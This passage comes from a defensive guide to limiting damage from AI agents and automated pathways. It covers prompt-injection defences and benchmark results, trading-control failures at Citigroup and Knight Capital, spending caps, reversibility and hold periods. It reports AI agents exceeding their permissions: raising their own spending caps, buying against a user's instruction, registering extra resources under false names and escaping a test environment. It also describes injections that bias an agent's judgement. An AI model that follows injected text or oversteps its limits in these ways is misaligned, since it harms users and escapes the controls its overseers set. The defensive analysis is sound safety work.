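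| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.28% | 87.68% | 30.91% | 78.96% |
| CaMeL | 0.28% | 71.74% | 0.21% | 49.41% |
| ClawGuard | 7.00% | 84.06% | 6.56% | 65.48% |
| SARA | 0.62% | 81.16% | 0.63% | 67.14% |

CaMeL stopped the most attacks but also completed the fewest tasks, especially where the agent had to adapt. The loss was even greater with GPT-4o-mini, another older model, whose completion rate on AgentDyn fell from 65% to 25%. Writing a complete plan in advance is hard, so a stronger model's completion rate might fall less.

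ClawGuard did much worse here than in its creators' tests. One likely reason is that the same model runs the agent and writes the rules, and the older models used here probably wrote looser rules. Zhao and colleagues found that ClawGuard protected weaker models less well.

SARA's strong results come from its own designers, and the attacks used four standard wordings that were not adapted to SARA. A defence that relies on a language model's judgement would probably do worse than 0.63% against someone who rewrote the text hundreds of times, as in the experiment with the 40 vulnerable tasks.

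#### When the text is also the evidence

These designs are good at stopping actions that the user never requested, but much less useful when the action is permitted and the hidden text affects only the judgement behind it. Zhao and colleagues describe six attacks of this kind that got past ClawGuard. In one, a skill file for reviewing websites told the agent to give a high score to any site about sustainable energy without reviewing it. ClawGuard's rules did not block this because the agent used no forbidden command or file.

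The lamp refund has the same problem. The retailer wants refunds paid, but the model has to read the customer's email to decide whether to pay, and the email contains the injection. With CaMeL, the retailer could fix the plan in advance: read the email, classify the complaint, and pay if the lamp arrived broken. The injection couldn't change the plan, but it could still lead the second model to classify a complaint about colour as damage.

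The retailer can limit the damage from such a mistake by having its program take the amount and the customer's account from the order record, and accept only "damaged", "undelivered" or "other" from the model. Instructions hidden in an email can then only affect the category, which customers could already choose from the old menu. The model should not see product descriptions or other text that third parties can write, since that text could change the outcome of other people's claims.

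Even then, many individually valid refunds can add up to a large loss. SARA clears its records at the end of each task, so it wouldn't detect that 500 customers had used the same trick in a day. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling AI agents. For a single pathway that pays money, though, a daily maximum enforced outside the model would at least cap the loss.

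## Setting hard limits on money and operations

A daily maximum on payments works even when nobody can tell false claims from genuine ones. The system only has to add up what it has paid that day and stop at a set figure. The same method can limit operations such as blocking addresses, deleting files or sending orders to an exchange.

Such a limit can be hard or soft. A hard limit stops the action, and the person or program acting cannot override it. A soft limit produces a warning that they can dismiss. Accidents at two trading firms show why the difference matters. Nobody attacked either firm, but a limit works the same way whether a typing error or an outsider sets off the action.

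### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order software had one box for the value of the sale and another for units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created an order to sell 349 stocks for a total of $444 billion.

The trader then checked a field that should have shown the total value. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied the number of units by minus one instead of by the price, and the field showed minus 58 million. The trader saw the expected digits and went ahead.

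*Final Notice* (2024), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes the warning that followed. A pop-up window listed 711 alerts, with only the first 18 lines visible. Sixty-five were hard blocks. The trader dismissed all the others without scrolling down to read them, which the system allowed.

Published figures for the accident vary because the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) includes some sums that the Prudential Regulation Authority's notice leaves out. The table combines figures from both notices.

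| What happened | Value | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered an order | $444 billion | Both |
| Hard blocks in the order software stopped part of it | $248 billion | FCA |
| The order software passed on the rest | $196 billion | Both |
| A program that sells gradually over the day received most of this | $189 billion | FCA |
| Other controls suspended orders during the sale | $163 billion | Both |
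| The program sold shares | $1.4 billion | Both |

Another pop-up displayed the $196 billion total before the orders went through, and the trader clicked "OK". About 15 minutes later, the trader noticed the mistake, which the firm's monitoring teams had missed, and cancelled the remaining orders. The FCA puts the firm's loss at $48 million. The two regulators fined the firm a further £61.6 million.

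The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of an order, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion per stock, but the order averaged $1.27 billion per stock, so the same total spread evenly would not have exceeded it. Citigroup later lowered this limit to $250 million. That would still allow an order of up to $87 billion across 349 stocks, so preventing very large orders requires a limit on total value.

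The whole order also had a soft limit of $100 million. The order set it off, but the software could not calculate the total without the missing price data. The alert, at the bottom of the list of 711, showed only that the total was unavailable. Every limit therefore needs a rule for missing data. Otherwise, an outsider who can interrupt a data feed may be able to switch the limit off. The safest rule is usually to stop. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, recommends having substitute data ready, such as the previous day's closing price.

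Another control suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had widened the permitted movement from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the setting again until after the accident, more than two years later.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a mistake in a software update.

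Knight used a program called a router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. A technician installed a new version on seven servers but missed the eighth, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code used to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had since moved the function that counted the shares and had not retested the code. When the market opened, the eighth server kept trading for customers whose orders it had already completed. It made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

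Knight had several limits, but none could stop the router. Some checked orders before they reached it, when the orders were still correct. A price limit kept the router from trading more than 9.5% away from the market price, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

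Senior staff could see the positions growing on the firm's risk monitor. The monitor couldn't stop new orders because Knight had not connected it to order entry. It also sent no alerts, did not show what the limits were, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and one attempted repair spread the problem to the other seven servers. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so even a quick human response would have been expensive.

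The SEC points out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For instance, a hard limit could have stopped the router from trading more shares than the customer had ordered. In its announcement of the case, the SEC (2013) also criticised Knight's reviews of its controls, which had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked instead of considering how the router might malfunction. A list of existing limits won't show which ones are missing, so it is safer to go through the inventory of pathways and check what limits the largest possible effect of each.

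Soft limits are still useful because some unusually large orders are genuine. A firm could set a soft limit just above its ordinary activity and a hard limit at the most it can afford to lose. FINRA recommends that staff who release an order after a soft warning record their reasons, and that a supervisor review those reasons. This is realistic only when warnings are rare. In a fully automatic pathway, nobody reads the warning by default, so it has to go to someone who can stop the pathway.

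### Kinds of limit and how outsiders get around them

| Kind of limit | Example | What an outsider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | No refund above $200 | Split a large claim into small ones, or repeat it |
| Per period | At most $30,000 of refunds a day | Take the full amount every day, or use it up so that genuine customers have to wait |
| Per counterparty (the other party to a payment or trade) | At most $400 a month to one customer | Open or steal many accounts |
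| Rate | At most 50 refunds an hour | Make every claim as large as possible |
| Price | No purchase more than 5% above the last price | Raise the price in small steps, or falsify the price used for comparison |
| Total exposure | At most $300,000 of loans against one token at any time | Borrow up to the limit before anyone else can |

Limits that each look strict can still allow a large loss when combined. A retailer that caps refunds at $200 each and 50 an hour could pay out $240,000 in a day. A designer should multiply the limits to find the maximum daily payout before relying on them.

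People usually get around a limit on single actions by splitting a large action into smaller ones, and honest staff do this too. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an earlier accident at Citigroup in 2018. The firm had to buy and sell the same number of shares for a client at the day's closing price, but the exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part just in time. They missed the deadline with the second part and did not notice the rejected sale until later. The firm had bought 2 million shares without selling any, which pushed up the price, and it lost $2.7 million when the price fell back. The exchange's limit did not restrict the total, and it contributed to the loss by stopping only part of a combined operation. Where two actions belong together, the system should check both before carrying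 out either.

Outsiders who know the limit can split their actions more precisely to stay under it. The rules of a blockchain lending program are often public, and Dotcom warns in *Defensive Protocol Design* that attackers may divide a theft into transactions that are each just below the limit. He suggests adding a separate monitor with secret criteria. A simpler remedy is to apply the limit to the total of all transactions over a period, which makes splitting pointless even if everyone knows the limit.

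A limit per customer needs to be backed by a limit on the total across all customers. If a new account costs an attacker $5 to set up and can collect $400 a month, the attacker will keep opening accounts.

Limits on total exposure can also reduce losses through forgotten pathways. In October 2025, attackers took $1.8 million from Abracadabra, a cryptocurrency lending platform, through six lending programs it no longer used. Dotcom credits the programs' lending limits with saving the platform, which could cover the loss from its own funds.

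A hard limit is suitable only where blocking further actions is safer than allowing them. A railway that allowed only ten emergency stops a day might ignore the eleventh, which could be the genuine one. In such cases, it is better to limit how long each action lasts or how far it reaches.

### Why the limit belongs where the action happens

Knight's checks failed because the fault occurred after them. A limit can catch only faults that occur before it, so the best place for it is the last step before the action takes effect. For a payment, that place is the program or bank that releases the money.

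In *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to AI agents that trade cryptocurrency. They place a program between the agent and the exchange, and assume that someone may have manipulated everything the agent sends. The program limits the size of positions, the use of borrowed money, the number of orders and the difference between the expected and actual price. It can reduce an oversized order to the permitted size instead of rejecting it.

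The researchers replayed three months of real Bitcoin and Ether prices and added simulated attacks. The account's largest fall from an earlier peak was 46.4% without the program and 3.2% with it, although about 73% of the attacks still got past the program. The limits therefore reduced the potential losses even from attacks they didn't block. But smaller positions lose less in any falling market, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to the attacks.

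Borjigin and colleagues also show how an exposure limit restricts the loss. If each dollar of exposure can lose at most L dollars in one step, and the limit keeps exposure to B dollars, then

loss in one step ≤ L × B.

For example, if a price can fall by at most 20% before the next check, a $10,000 position can lose at most $2,000, even if an outsider has completely misled the agent. But this limits the loss for only one step, and the agent could take a new position and lose again. The designer therefore also needs a limit on losses over a longer period.

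The last step usually has the least information. A bank can see a refund's amount and recipient, but not the customer's description of the damage. Earlier checks are therefore still useful for deciding which claims to pay, while the limit at the end caps how much money is lost when those checks fail.

The program also has to count correctly when several requests arrive together. Suppose $200 remains under the daily cap and ten claims for $200 arrive at the same moment. If the program checks all ten before recording any payment, it will pay $2,000. It should reserve the money for each claim before it considers the next one.

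### Two working models

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) contains the US market access rule, which applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. A broker must set limits in advance on the total each customer may trade and the total it may trade for itself. Its systems must reject any order that would exceed these limits, appears to be a duplicate, or has an unreasonable price or size.

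The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these limits. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day, so a customer who might profit from a higher limit can't raise it. The broker may use another company's software, but that company must be independent of the customer. The rule leaves the dollar figures to brokers, who should be able to explain how each one meaningfully limits their exposure.

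Knight was already subject to this rule when its router failed, so a legal duty to have limits does not guarantee that they work. FINRA still finds brokers with limits too high for their business, and others that raise a limit temporarily and fail to lower it. Some have separate controls on different connections and never consider them together, so a customer with a $10 million limit on each of ten connections has a total limit of $100 million.

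Variable recurring payments in the UK apply similar ideas to household bills. A customer gives a company permission to collect varying amounts from a bank account, and approves the terms with the bank. OBIE's *Variable Recurring Payments*, part of the UK's open banking standards, lists these terms:

- the account that receives the money
- the most that one payment can be
- the most that all payments can add up to in a period, which can be anything from a day to a year
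- an expiry date, although the customer can choose to leave the permission open-ended

If a company requests more than the maximum a customer has set for a variable recurring payment, the bank will probably reject the payment, according to Plaid's *What are Variable Recurring Payments (VRPs)?*. Because the bank enforces the limit, the company cannot get around it by changing its own software. The customer can also cancel at any time, as Yapily's *Recurring Payments* (2026) explains. With a direct debit, the customer sets no maximum in advance and relies largely on refunds.

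Suppose the customer allows £50 per payment and £200 per calendar month. The monthly limit stops the company from taking £50 as often as it likes, but the company could still take four payments of £50 on 31 January and four more the next day, because the count starts again each month. The standard reduces this problem in the first month by scaling the limit to the days that remain. A customer who gives permission on 21 June has ten of the month's 30 days left, so the limit for June is about £67.

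Plaid also notes that the bank doesn't restrict the amounts when the customer sets up the permission. A company can therefore ask for a much higher limit than it expects to need, and that limit will offer little protection to a customer who approves it without reading.

### A daily cap for the retailer

The hypothetical retailer limits each refund to $200 but has no limit on the total. Suppose it needs two days to notice an attack and stop it. If outsiders submit 10,000 false claims a day for $200 each, the retailer loses

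10,000 × $200 × 2 = $4 million.

The managers now cap all refunds paid without review at $30,000 a day. However many false claims arrive, the loss cannot exceed the cap multiplied by the number of days:

$30,000 × 2 = $60,000.

Halving the cap would halve the largest possible loss, and so would stopping the attack in one day instead of two. The cap has to apply to any 24-hour period. If the count reset at midnight, a 48-hour attack that began at 11 p.m. would fall on three dates and could take $90,000.

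Genuine refunds average $20,000 a day, so the cap leaves room for a 50% increase. If claims arrive independently and their amounts have a standard deviation of $40, the daily total has a standard deviation of about $1,300. The cap is then nearly eight standard deviations above the average, so chance alone would almost never push refunds that high. A surge in genuine refunds is more likely to have a common cause, such as a faulty batch of lamps or returns after Christmas. The managers could raise the cap to $60,000 for January, as long as it falls again automatically at the end of the month. While the higher cap applied, the largest possible loss would be $120,000.

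#### When attackers fill the cap

Attackers can also use the cap to shut out genuine customers. Only 150 claims of $200 would reach the $30,000 cap, which would take about 22 minutes at 10,000 claims a day. Every genuine customer who claimed later would have to wait.

Having staff review the remaining claims, about 10,350 a day at $6 each, would cost $62,100 a day, more than twice what the cap allows the attackers to take. The retailer therefore also needs a limit on reviews and a way to decide whose claims staff should examine first.

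A smaller cap for new accounts would help, because these are the easiest accounts for an attacker to obtain in large numbers. Suppose that at most $5,000 of the $30,000 can go to accounts less than 90 days old. Over two days, fraud through these accounts cannot exceed

$5,000 × 2 = $10,000.

At least $25,000 a day then remains for established customers, which is enough for an ordinary day because all genuine refunds together average $20,000. Genuine new customers still have a problem, because 25 false claims would use up their share. The limit on total losses remains $60,000, since attackers may also have older accounts.

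They could steal such accounts, or open their own and wait 90 days. If each account could receive only one automatic refund a day, they would need 125 older accounts to use up the other $25,000. The retailer could make this harder by treating accounts with the same payment card or delivery address as one customer, but people who share a home would then sometimes block each other's refunds.

### Spending limits for AI agents

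An AI agent with access to a payment account can buy things without asking each time. A prompt telling it to spend no more than $30 is not a hard limit, because the model may misread the instruction or follow an injected one instead. *I-HITL* (2026) reports that agents raised their own spending caps in an October 2026 test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale. The limit must therefore be set where the agent cannot change it.

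#### Signed payment mandates

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the shop accepts the order because the agent has a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. Only the company that provides the agent has a record of the instruction not to buy.

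A payment mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has approved, can carry such an instruction to the shop. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses such records. Under Luitel's proposal, the agent's provider would turn the user's request into explicit limits and show them to the user for approval before the agent started. The shop would then check the purchase against those limits at checkout.

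The signature proves only that the limits are the ones the user approved. If the provider mistranslates the request and the user doesn't notice, the shop will enforce the wrong limits, much as Drift's software accepted valid signatures from people who had misunderstood what they were signing. Luitel also points out that AP2 does not settle who bears the loss.

#### Budgets that sub-agents share

An agent may divide a job among other agents, called sub-agents. Suppose a user allows an agent to spend $100 and it creates five sub-agents. If each sub-agent also has a limit of $100, the six of them can spend $600. The agent could instead give each sub-agent $20, but then one that needed $30 couldn't buy what it needed, even if another had money left over. A shared $100 budget avoids both problems, as long as every purchase goes through one program that reserves the money first.

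*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a system that adds up everything an agent and its sub-agents obtain under the same authority. Splitting a purchase or issuing a new permission does not reset the total. Zhu and Wang prove that, under certain assumptions, splitting cannot evade the limits. One assumption is that the system can recognise when different account names belong to the same agent. Otherwise, sub-agents could get around a shared limit in the same way as a customer with many accounts.

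They also show that a budget in dollars can miss the main danger. In one example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on a computer that can only read certain data. It makes a valid payment of $20, but the computer comes with administrator access to other systems. In another, the agent is entitled to one free worker program and signs up for four under different names, at no cost. A refund can be misleading too, because the agent may get its money back and keep the access it bought.

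Their system therefore quarantines each new resource until a program has checked what it can do. In tests, it accepted all 20 harmless sequences of actions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The researchers constructed these sequences themselves, so the results don't show how well the system would work if a supplier described its product inaccurately.

#### What banks were doing in late 2026

In October 2026 the American firms JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup each said that they did not allow customers' outside AI agents to log in and move money, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all the customer's permissions, and the bank can't tell the two apart. JPMorgan and Citigroup still let customers share information such as account balances through approved services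 that cannot make payments. Schwab was developing similar connections.

Wells Fargo did not block agents, but its new terms treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 contain a similar provision, in case a customer gives an agent access anyway. Customers who give an agent access may therefore have to bear any resulting losses themselves. They could limit these losses by giving the agent a separate account with a small balance and no overdraft.

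Banks have also tightened the limits on their own agents after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* cites unnamed sources who say banks now restrict how long their agents can run and block their access to passwords and activity records. A time limit alone may still allow a lot of damage, since Knight's router did its harm in only 45 minutes. One source said banks also limit how much work an agent can do.

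## Preferring actions that can be undone

A daily cap limits how much a pathway can do before someone stops it, but the damage also depends on how much the organisation can undo afterwards. An administrator can delete a firewall rule that blocks the wrong address, but the organisation may never recover money transferred to a thief. When two actions would serve the same purpose, it is usually safer to pre-authorise the one that is easier to undo.

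An action is reversible if someone who already has the power to do so can fully restore the earlier state. It is compensable if nobody can undo it exactly but someone can make up for its effects at a known and accepted cost. Any other action is irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a study of AI agents whose users change their minds partway through a task, gives examples of each. Creating a file is reversible because the file can be deleted. Booking a ticket is compensable if it can be cancelled for a fee, as is sending a mistaken email, which can be followed by a correction. Deleting the only copy of important data is irreversible.

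A cleverer agent can't reduce these costs once it has acted, because the airline charges the same cancellation fee whoever cancels. Zhai and colleagues conclude that designers can reduce the costs only by changing the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel, or by delaying the irreversible steps.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a strict test for whether an AI agent's action is reversible. Exact restoration requires that

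1. the system recorded the earlier state in full,
2. the person or program that acted can already write that state back without anyone else's help, and
3. no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Many apparent undo functions do not fully reverse an action. An audit log may record the earlier state without giving anyone the ability to restore it. Deleting a public message removes the text, but the people who read it still know what it said.

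The hypothetical retailer knows exactly how much money it had before it paid a refund, but it can't take the money back out of the customer's account. It can cancel a refund that hasn't gone out yet, but this fully restores the earlier situation only if the retailer hasn't told the customer to expect the money.

### Sorting actions into five classes

Waghmare and Sufi divide actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples in the table are illustrations.

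| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Booking a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
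| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Sending a confidential file to an outsider | Never act alone |

An action with several effects belongs to the class of its worst effect. An action that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4, so a gap in the records leads to an unnecessary question instead of an unreviewed action.

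Researchers classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. Of these, 333 have no effect on anything outside the agent. Among the other 203, the researchers labelled 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable.

These labels are drafts prepared with AI assistance, and a review cast doubt on many of them. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Agreement was lowest for the "restorable" label, which the review kept for just one of 31 tools. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might see the change, so the review doesn't establish which labels are right. But it suggests that designers should test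 any claim that an action is restorable before relying on it.

#### Would the classes have stopped real attacks?

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to records of 2,158 earlier agent runs, of which 949 included a prompt injection. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of these. A guard based on the classes would have paused all 29 actions to ask for approval. A simpler rule, which pauses whenever an agent is about to write or change something, would have paused 18 of them.

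The other 11 cases all depended on how the guard treats web pages. A request for a page can carry information to whoever runs the site, so once an agent has read any data, the guard treats a request to an unlisted site as a possible disclosure. When the researchers counted these requests as ordinary reading, the guard also caught only 18. Its advantage came from this one check, which a designer could add to the simpler rule without adopting all five classes.

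The guard also did not reduce the number of approval requests. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. Saving copies of private files before changing them would have removed only one of those requests, because few of the recorded actions qualified. Classifying actions does little to reduce interruptions if most actions remain hard to undo, so designers also have to make the actions themselves easier to undo.

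### Saving the earlier state

The most direct way to make an action reversible is to copy whatever it will change. The system should confirm that the copy exists before it acts. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, if the copy fails, the action returns to its original, stricter class. The copy also has to be enough to reverse every effect of the action. Restoring a file, for example, won't undo an email that was automatically sent to a customer when the file changed.

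Some systems are too large or too active to copy. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies several AI agents working on the same live systems, such as a group of servers, where every change takes effect at once. In its program, the inverse of each change must be registered before the change runs. If an agent replaces a server's configuration, for example, the inverse is to apply the old configuration again. Registering the inverse after something goes wrong would be too late, because the new configuration would already have overwritten the old one.

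#### How undoing can erase other people's work

Undoing an action can destroy changes that someone else has made since, even if it restores the earlier state perfectly. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. In another test, an agent created a database table and someone added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact earlier state but destroyed the new row. In a third, the command meant to undo an agent's change in Git removed a colleague's later change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

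A simple precaution is to restore the saved copy only if the file hasn't changed since the agent acted, and otherwise to let a person decide. A more ambitious method compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, then removes only the agent's edit. In tests, this worked when the agent's edit and the later one were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the program left the file alone. The tests used small artificial files and one change at a time, so they don't show what would happen if somebody were typing during the restoration.

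Recovery can also depend on details that are easy to overlook. In the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box. None of the three restored text in a formatted editor. An organisation should therefore test its undo procedure on the software it uses.

Systems designed to undo actions don't always succeed. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a program that lets people supervise an agent working across several applications. TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required it. Two ordinary agents with no restore function failed in all eight of theirs. Before users start a rollback, TaskVM also shows them which steps it can't undo, because wrongly implying that everything can be undone could lead them to trust the agent too much.

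### Compensating steps

If exact restoration is impossible, a second action may counteract the first. Databases have long used this approach. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses long database jobs that tie up data and delay other work. It proposes splitting each job into a series of smaller transactions, called a saga, and letting other work run between them. The database guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

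Suppose the steps are T₁, T₂ and T₃, and that C₁ and C₂ compensate for the first two. If T₃ fails without taking effect, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁.

The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. For instance, a program that opened an account and then paid money into it must recover the money before closing the account.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI agents. In their example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car. Their program keeps a log of each action and its result. It first retries the car booking if the fault may be temporary, then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it cancels the hotel and the flight, using the confirmation numbers in the log. On complex tasks, methods that leave the recovery to a language model needed 1.5 to 8 or more times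 as much time and model-generated text.

The program must identify which tool cancels which. It checks the tools' descriptions and the programmer's settings, and queries a language model if neither has the answer. If it finds no cancelling tool, it treats the original action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It would be dangerous in a payment system, because a transfer that nobody can cancel would count as harmless. It is much safer to treat an action as irreversible when no cancelling tool is found.

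#### What compensation leaves behind

Compensation aims for an acceptable state, which may differ from the state before the action. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have caused the shop to order more stock and add the customer to its mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to give money or store credit, whether to cancel the order, and whether to keep the customer on the list. No general rule can settle these questions, so somebody has to answer them for each kind of transaction.

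Reversing a single action, unlike restoring an old copy, can preserve other people's later work. A shop can reverse one customer's purchase without cancelling every sale made since. But effects that nobody planned for also remain. If a retailer's refunds for damaged goods automatically trigger orders for new stock, recovering the money from a false refund won't cancel the stock order, which has to be cancelled separately. The chains of actions listed in the inventory show where such extra steps are needed.

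Undoing a step can cost money, so the order of the steps matters. Suppose a car booking fails one time in ten, and cancelling a flight costs $80. An agent that books the flight first will pay an average of $8 per trip in cancellation fees because of failed car bookings. If cars are free to cancel, it can avoid this cost by booking the car first. In general, the step that is hardest to undo should come last, once the others have succeeded.

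### Choosing a milder action

A designer can often replace an irreversible action with a milder one that serves the immediate purpose. The milder action usually has its own drawbacks.

| Instead of | The system could | What this still costs |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an account | Suspend it | The owner can't use it in the meantime |
| Deleting a suspicious file | Move it to quarantine | Programs that need the file may stop working |
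| Wiping an infected computer | Disconnect it from the network | Its user may be unable to work |
| Sending an email | Save a draft | Someone has to read and send it |
| Refunding money | Give store credit, which the retailer can cancel until the customer spends it | Customers who wanted money are worse off |

#### A security system that takes only reversible steps alone

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system for finding intruders moving through a company's network. Its actions fall into three tiers. It gathers information freely. It takes reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, after a second program has checked the reasoning. Steps such as wiping data, destroying a login credential or shutting down part of the network need a person's approval. For each action it proposes, the system must also prepare an undo script that staff can run with one click.

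Elsewhere, though, the paper states that the system can't change anything on the network until a person approves. That would include the reversible steps, so it is unclear whether the system was meant to take any of them alone.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues report tests of the detection method but none of the undo scripts. On eight days of recorded network activity with staged attacks, the system found 87% of the attack events, and 91% of its alarms were correct. It took a median of 6.3 seconds to produce a recommendation for staff. The trained part of the system chooses only between four ways of investigating and giving a verdict. The results therefore support the detection method, but not the claim that staff can reverse a mistake with one click.

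#### Harm before anyone undoes the action

If such a system quarantined an inbox after every alarm, about nine of every 100 quarantines would be mistakes, assuming the same accuracy as in the test. Staff could restore each inbox in a second, but its owner might already have missed a deadline. Similarly, passengers in Poland were delayed even though the trains that strangers had stopped soon moved again.

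How long a mistake lasts often matters more than how easy it is to undo. If a false block costs a shop $5,000 an hour in lost sales and staff take two hours to notice, the shop loses $10,000 even if removing the block takes one click. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat reversibility as an addition to limits on severity, not a replacement for them.

### Hold periods

A hold period is a delay between a decision and its final effect, during which someone can cancel. Even an irreversible payment is easy to stop until the hold period ends. Drift removed such a delay from its administrative actions shortly before the theft.

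#### The retailer's refunds

Without a hold, the retailer's $30,000 daily cap and two-day response time allow a loss of $60,000. Suppose it now holds each refund before paying, and can cancel every refund still on hold when it stops the attack. The only money lost is then from false claims approved early enough for their hold to have ended:

worst loss = daily cap × max(0, days to stop − days held).

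The "max" keeps the result from falling below zero when the hold lasts longer than the attack. With a one-day hold, the retailer can lose $30,000 × (2 − 1) = $30,000.

| Hold | Worst loss | Genuine refunds waiting at any time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | None |
| 1 day | $30,000 | 500, worth $20,000 |
| 2 days | Nothing, but with no margin for error | 1,000, worth $40,000 |
| 3 days | Nothing, with a day to spare | 1,500, worth $60,000 |

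This protection makes genuine customers wait for their refunds, whether or not an attack happens. The managers could hold refunds only for accounts less than 90 days old. Most customers would then get their money at once, and thieves with only new accounts would get nothing. Thieves with older accounts could still take up to $60,000.

#### What the calculation assumes

The formula works only if staff can notice an attack while the refunds are still on hold. Suppose they check only money that has left the account, and need two days from the first false payment to notice the attack. With a three-day hold, they stop the attack on day five, and the retailer still loses $30,000 × (5 − 3) = $60,000. The hold has delayed the loss without reducing it. So someone has to watch the claims as they arrive, or a program has to raise an alarm when they rise unusually fast.

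Attackers can also choose when to start. An attack that begins on Friday evening might take four days to stop instead of two if nobody works at weekends, so a three-day hold would leave $30,000 at risk. The retailer could count the hold in working days or have someone on call.

Cancelling is also harder than in the formula, because genuine and false claims are waiting together. A careful attacker would make false claims of about $40, the usual average. Two days' refunds at the cap would then contain 1,500 claims, which would cost $9,000 for staff to review. Cancelling them all would cost less but would make honest customers claim again. The retailer could extend the hold while staff sort the claims, as long as people who submit claims cannot extend it themselves.

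The power to cancel needs protection too. If anyone could cancel a refund by replying to an email, an outsider could stop other people's refunds. Cancellation therefore needs its own row in the inventory.

#### Emergencies

Holds defeat the purpose of actions that have to be fast, such as emergency braking. A ten-minute hold on blocking traffic would outlast nearly all the attacks that Cloudflare counted.

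Designers can often split an action and delay only the irreversible part. If an account appears to be stolen, the system can suspend it at once to lock out the thief, then wait 30 days before deleting it so the owner has time to object. This doesn't work when the urgent step is itself irreversible, such as releasing water from a dam to prevent a collapse. Those cases need better evidence or tighter limits.

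### How reversal rights invite fraud

A right to reverse payments protects people from mistakes and theft, but someone can also use it to take money. Suppose a customer of the retailer buys a $40 lamp by card, gets a refund, and then asks the card company to reverse the original payment. If the reversal also succeeds, the customer has the lamp and a profit of $40. The retailer can contest the reversal if its staff notice the earlier refund, so the system should check every reversal request against past refunds.

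A system can lose money if it accepts payments that the sender can reverse but sends refunds that it can't recover. An outsider can pay by card, ask for a refund by bank transfer, and then reverse the card payment. Sending refunds only to the original card prevents this. It also makes a stolen account less useful to a thief, who can't direct the refund elsewhere.

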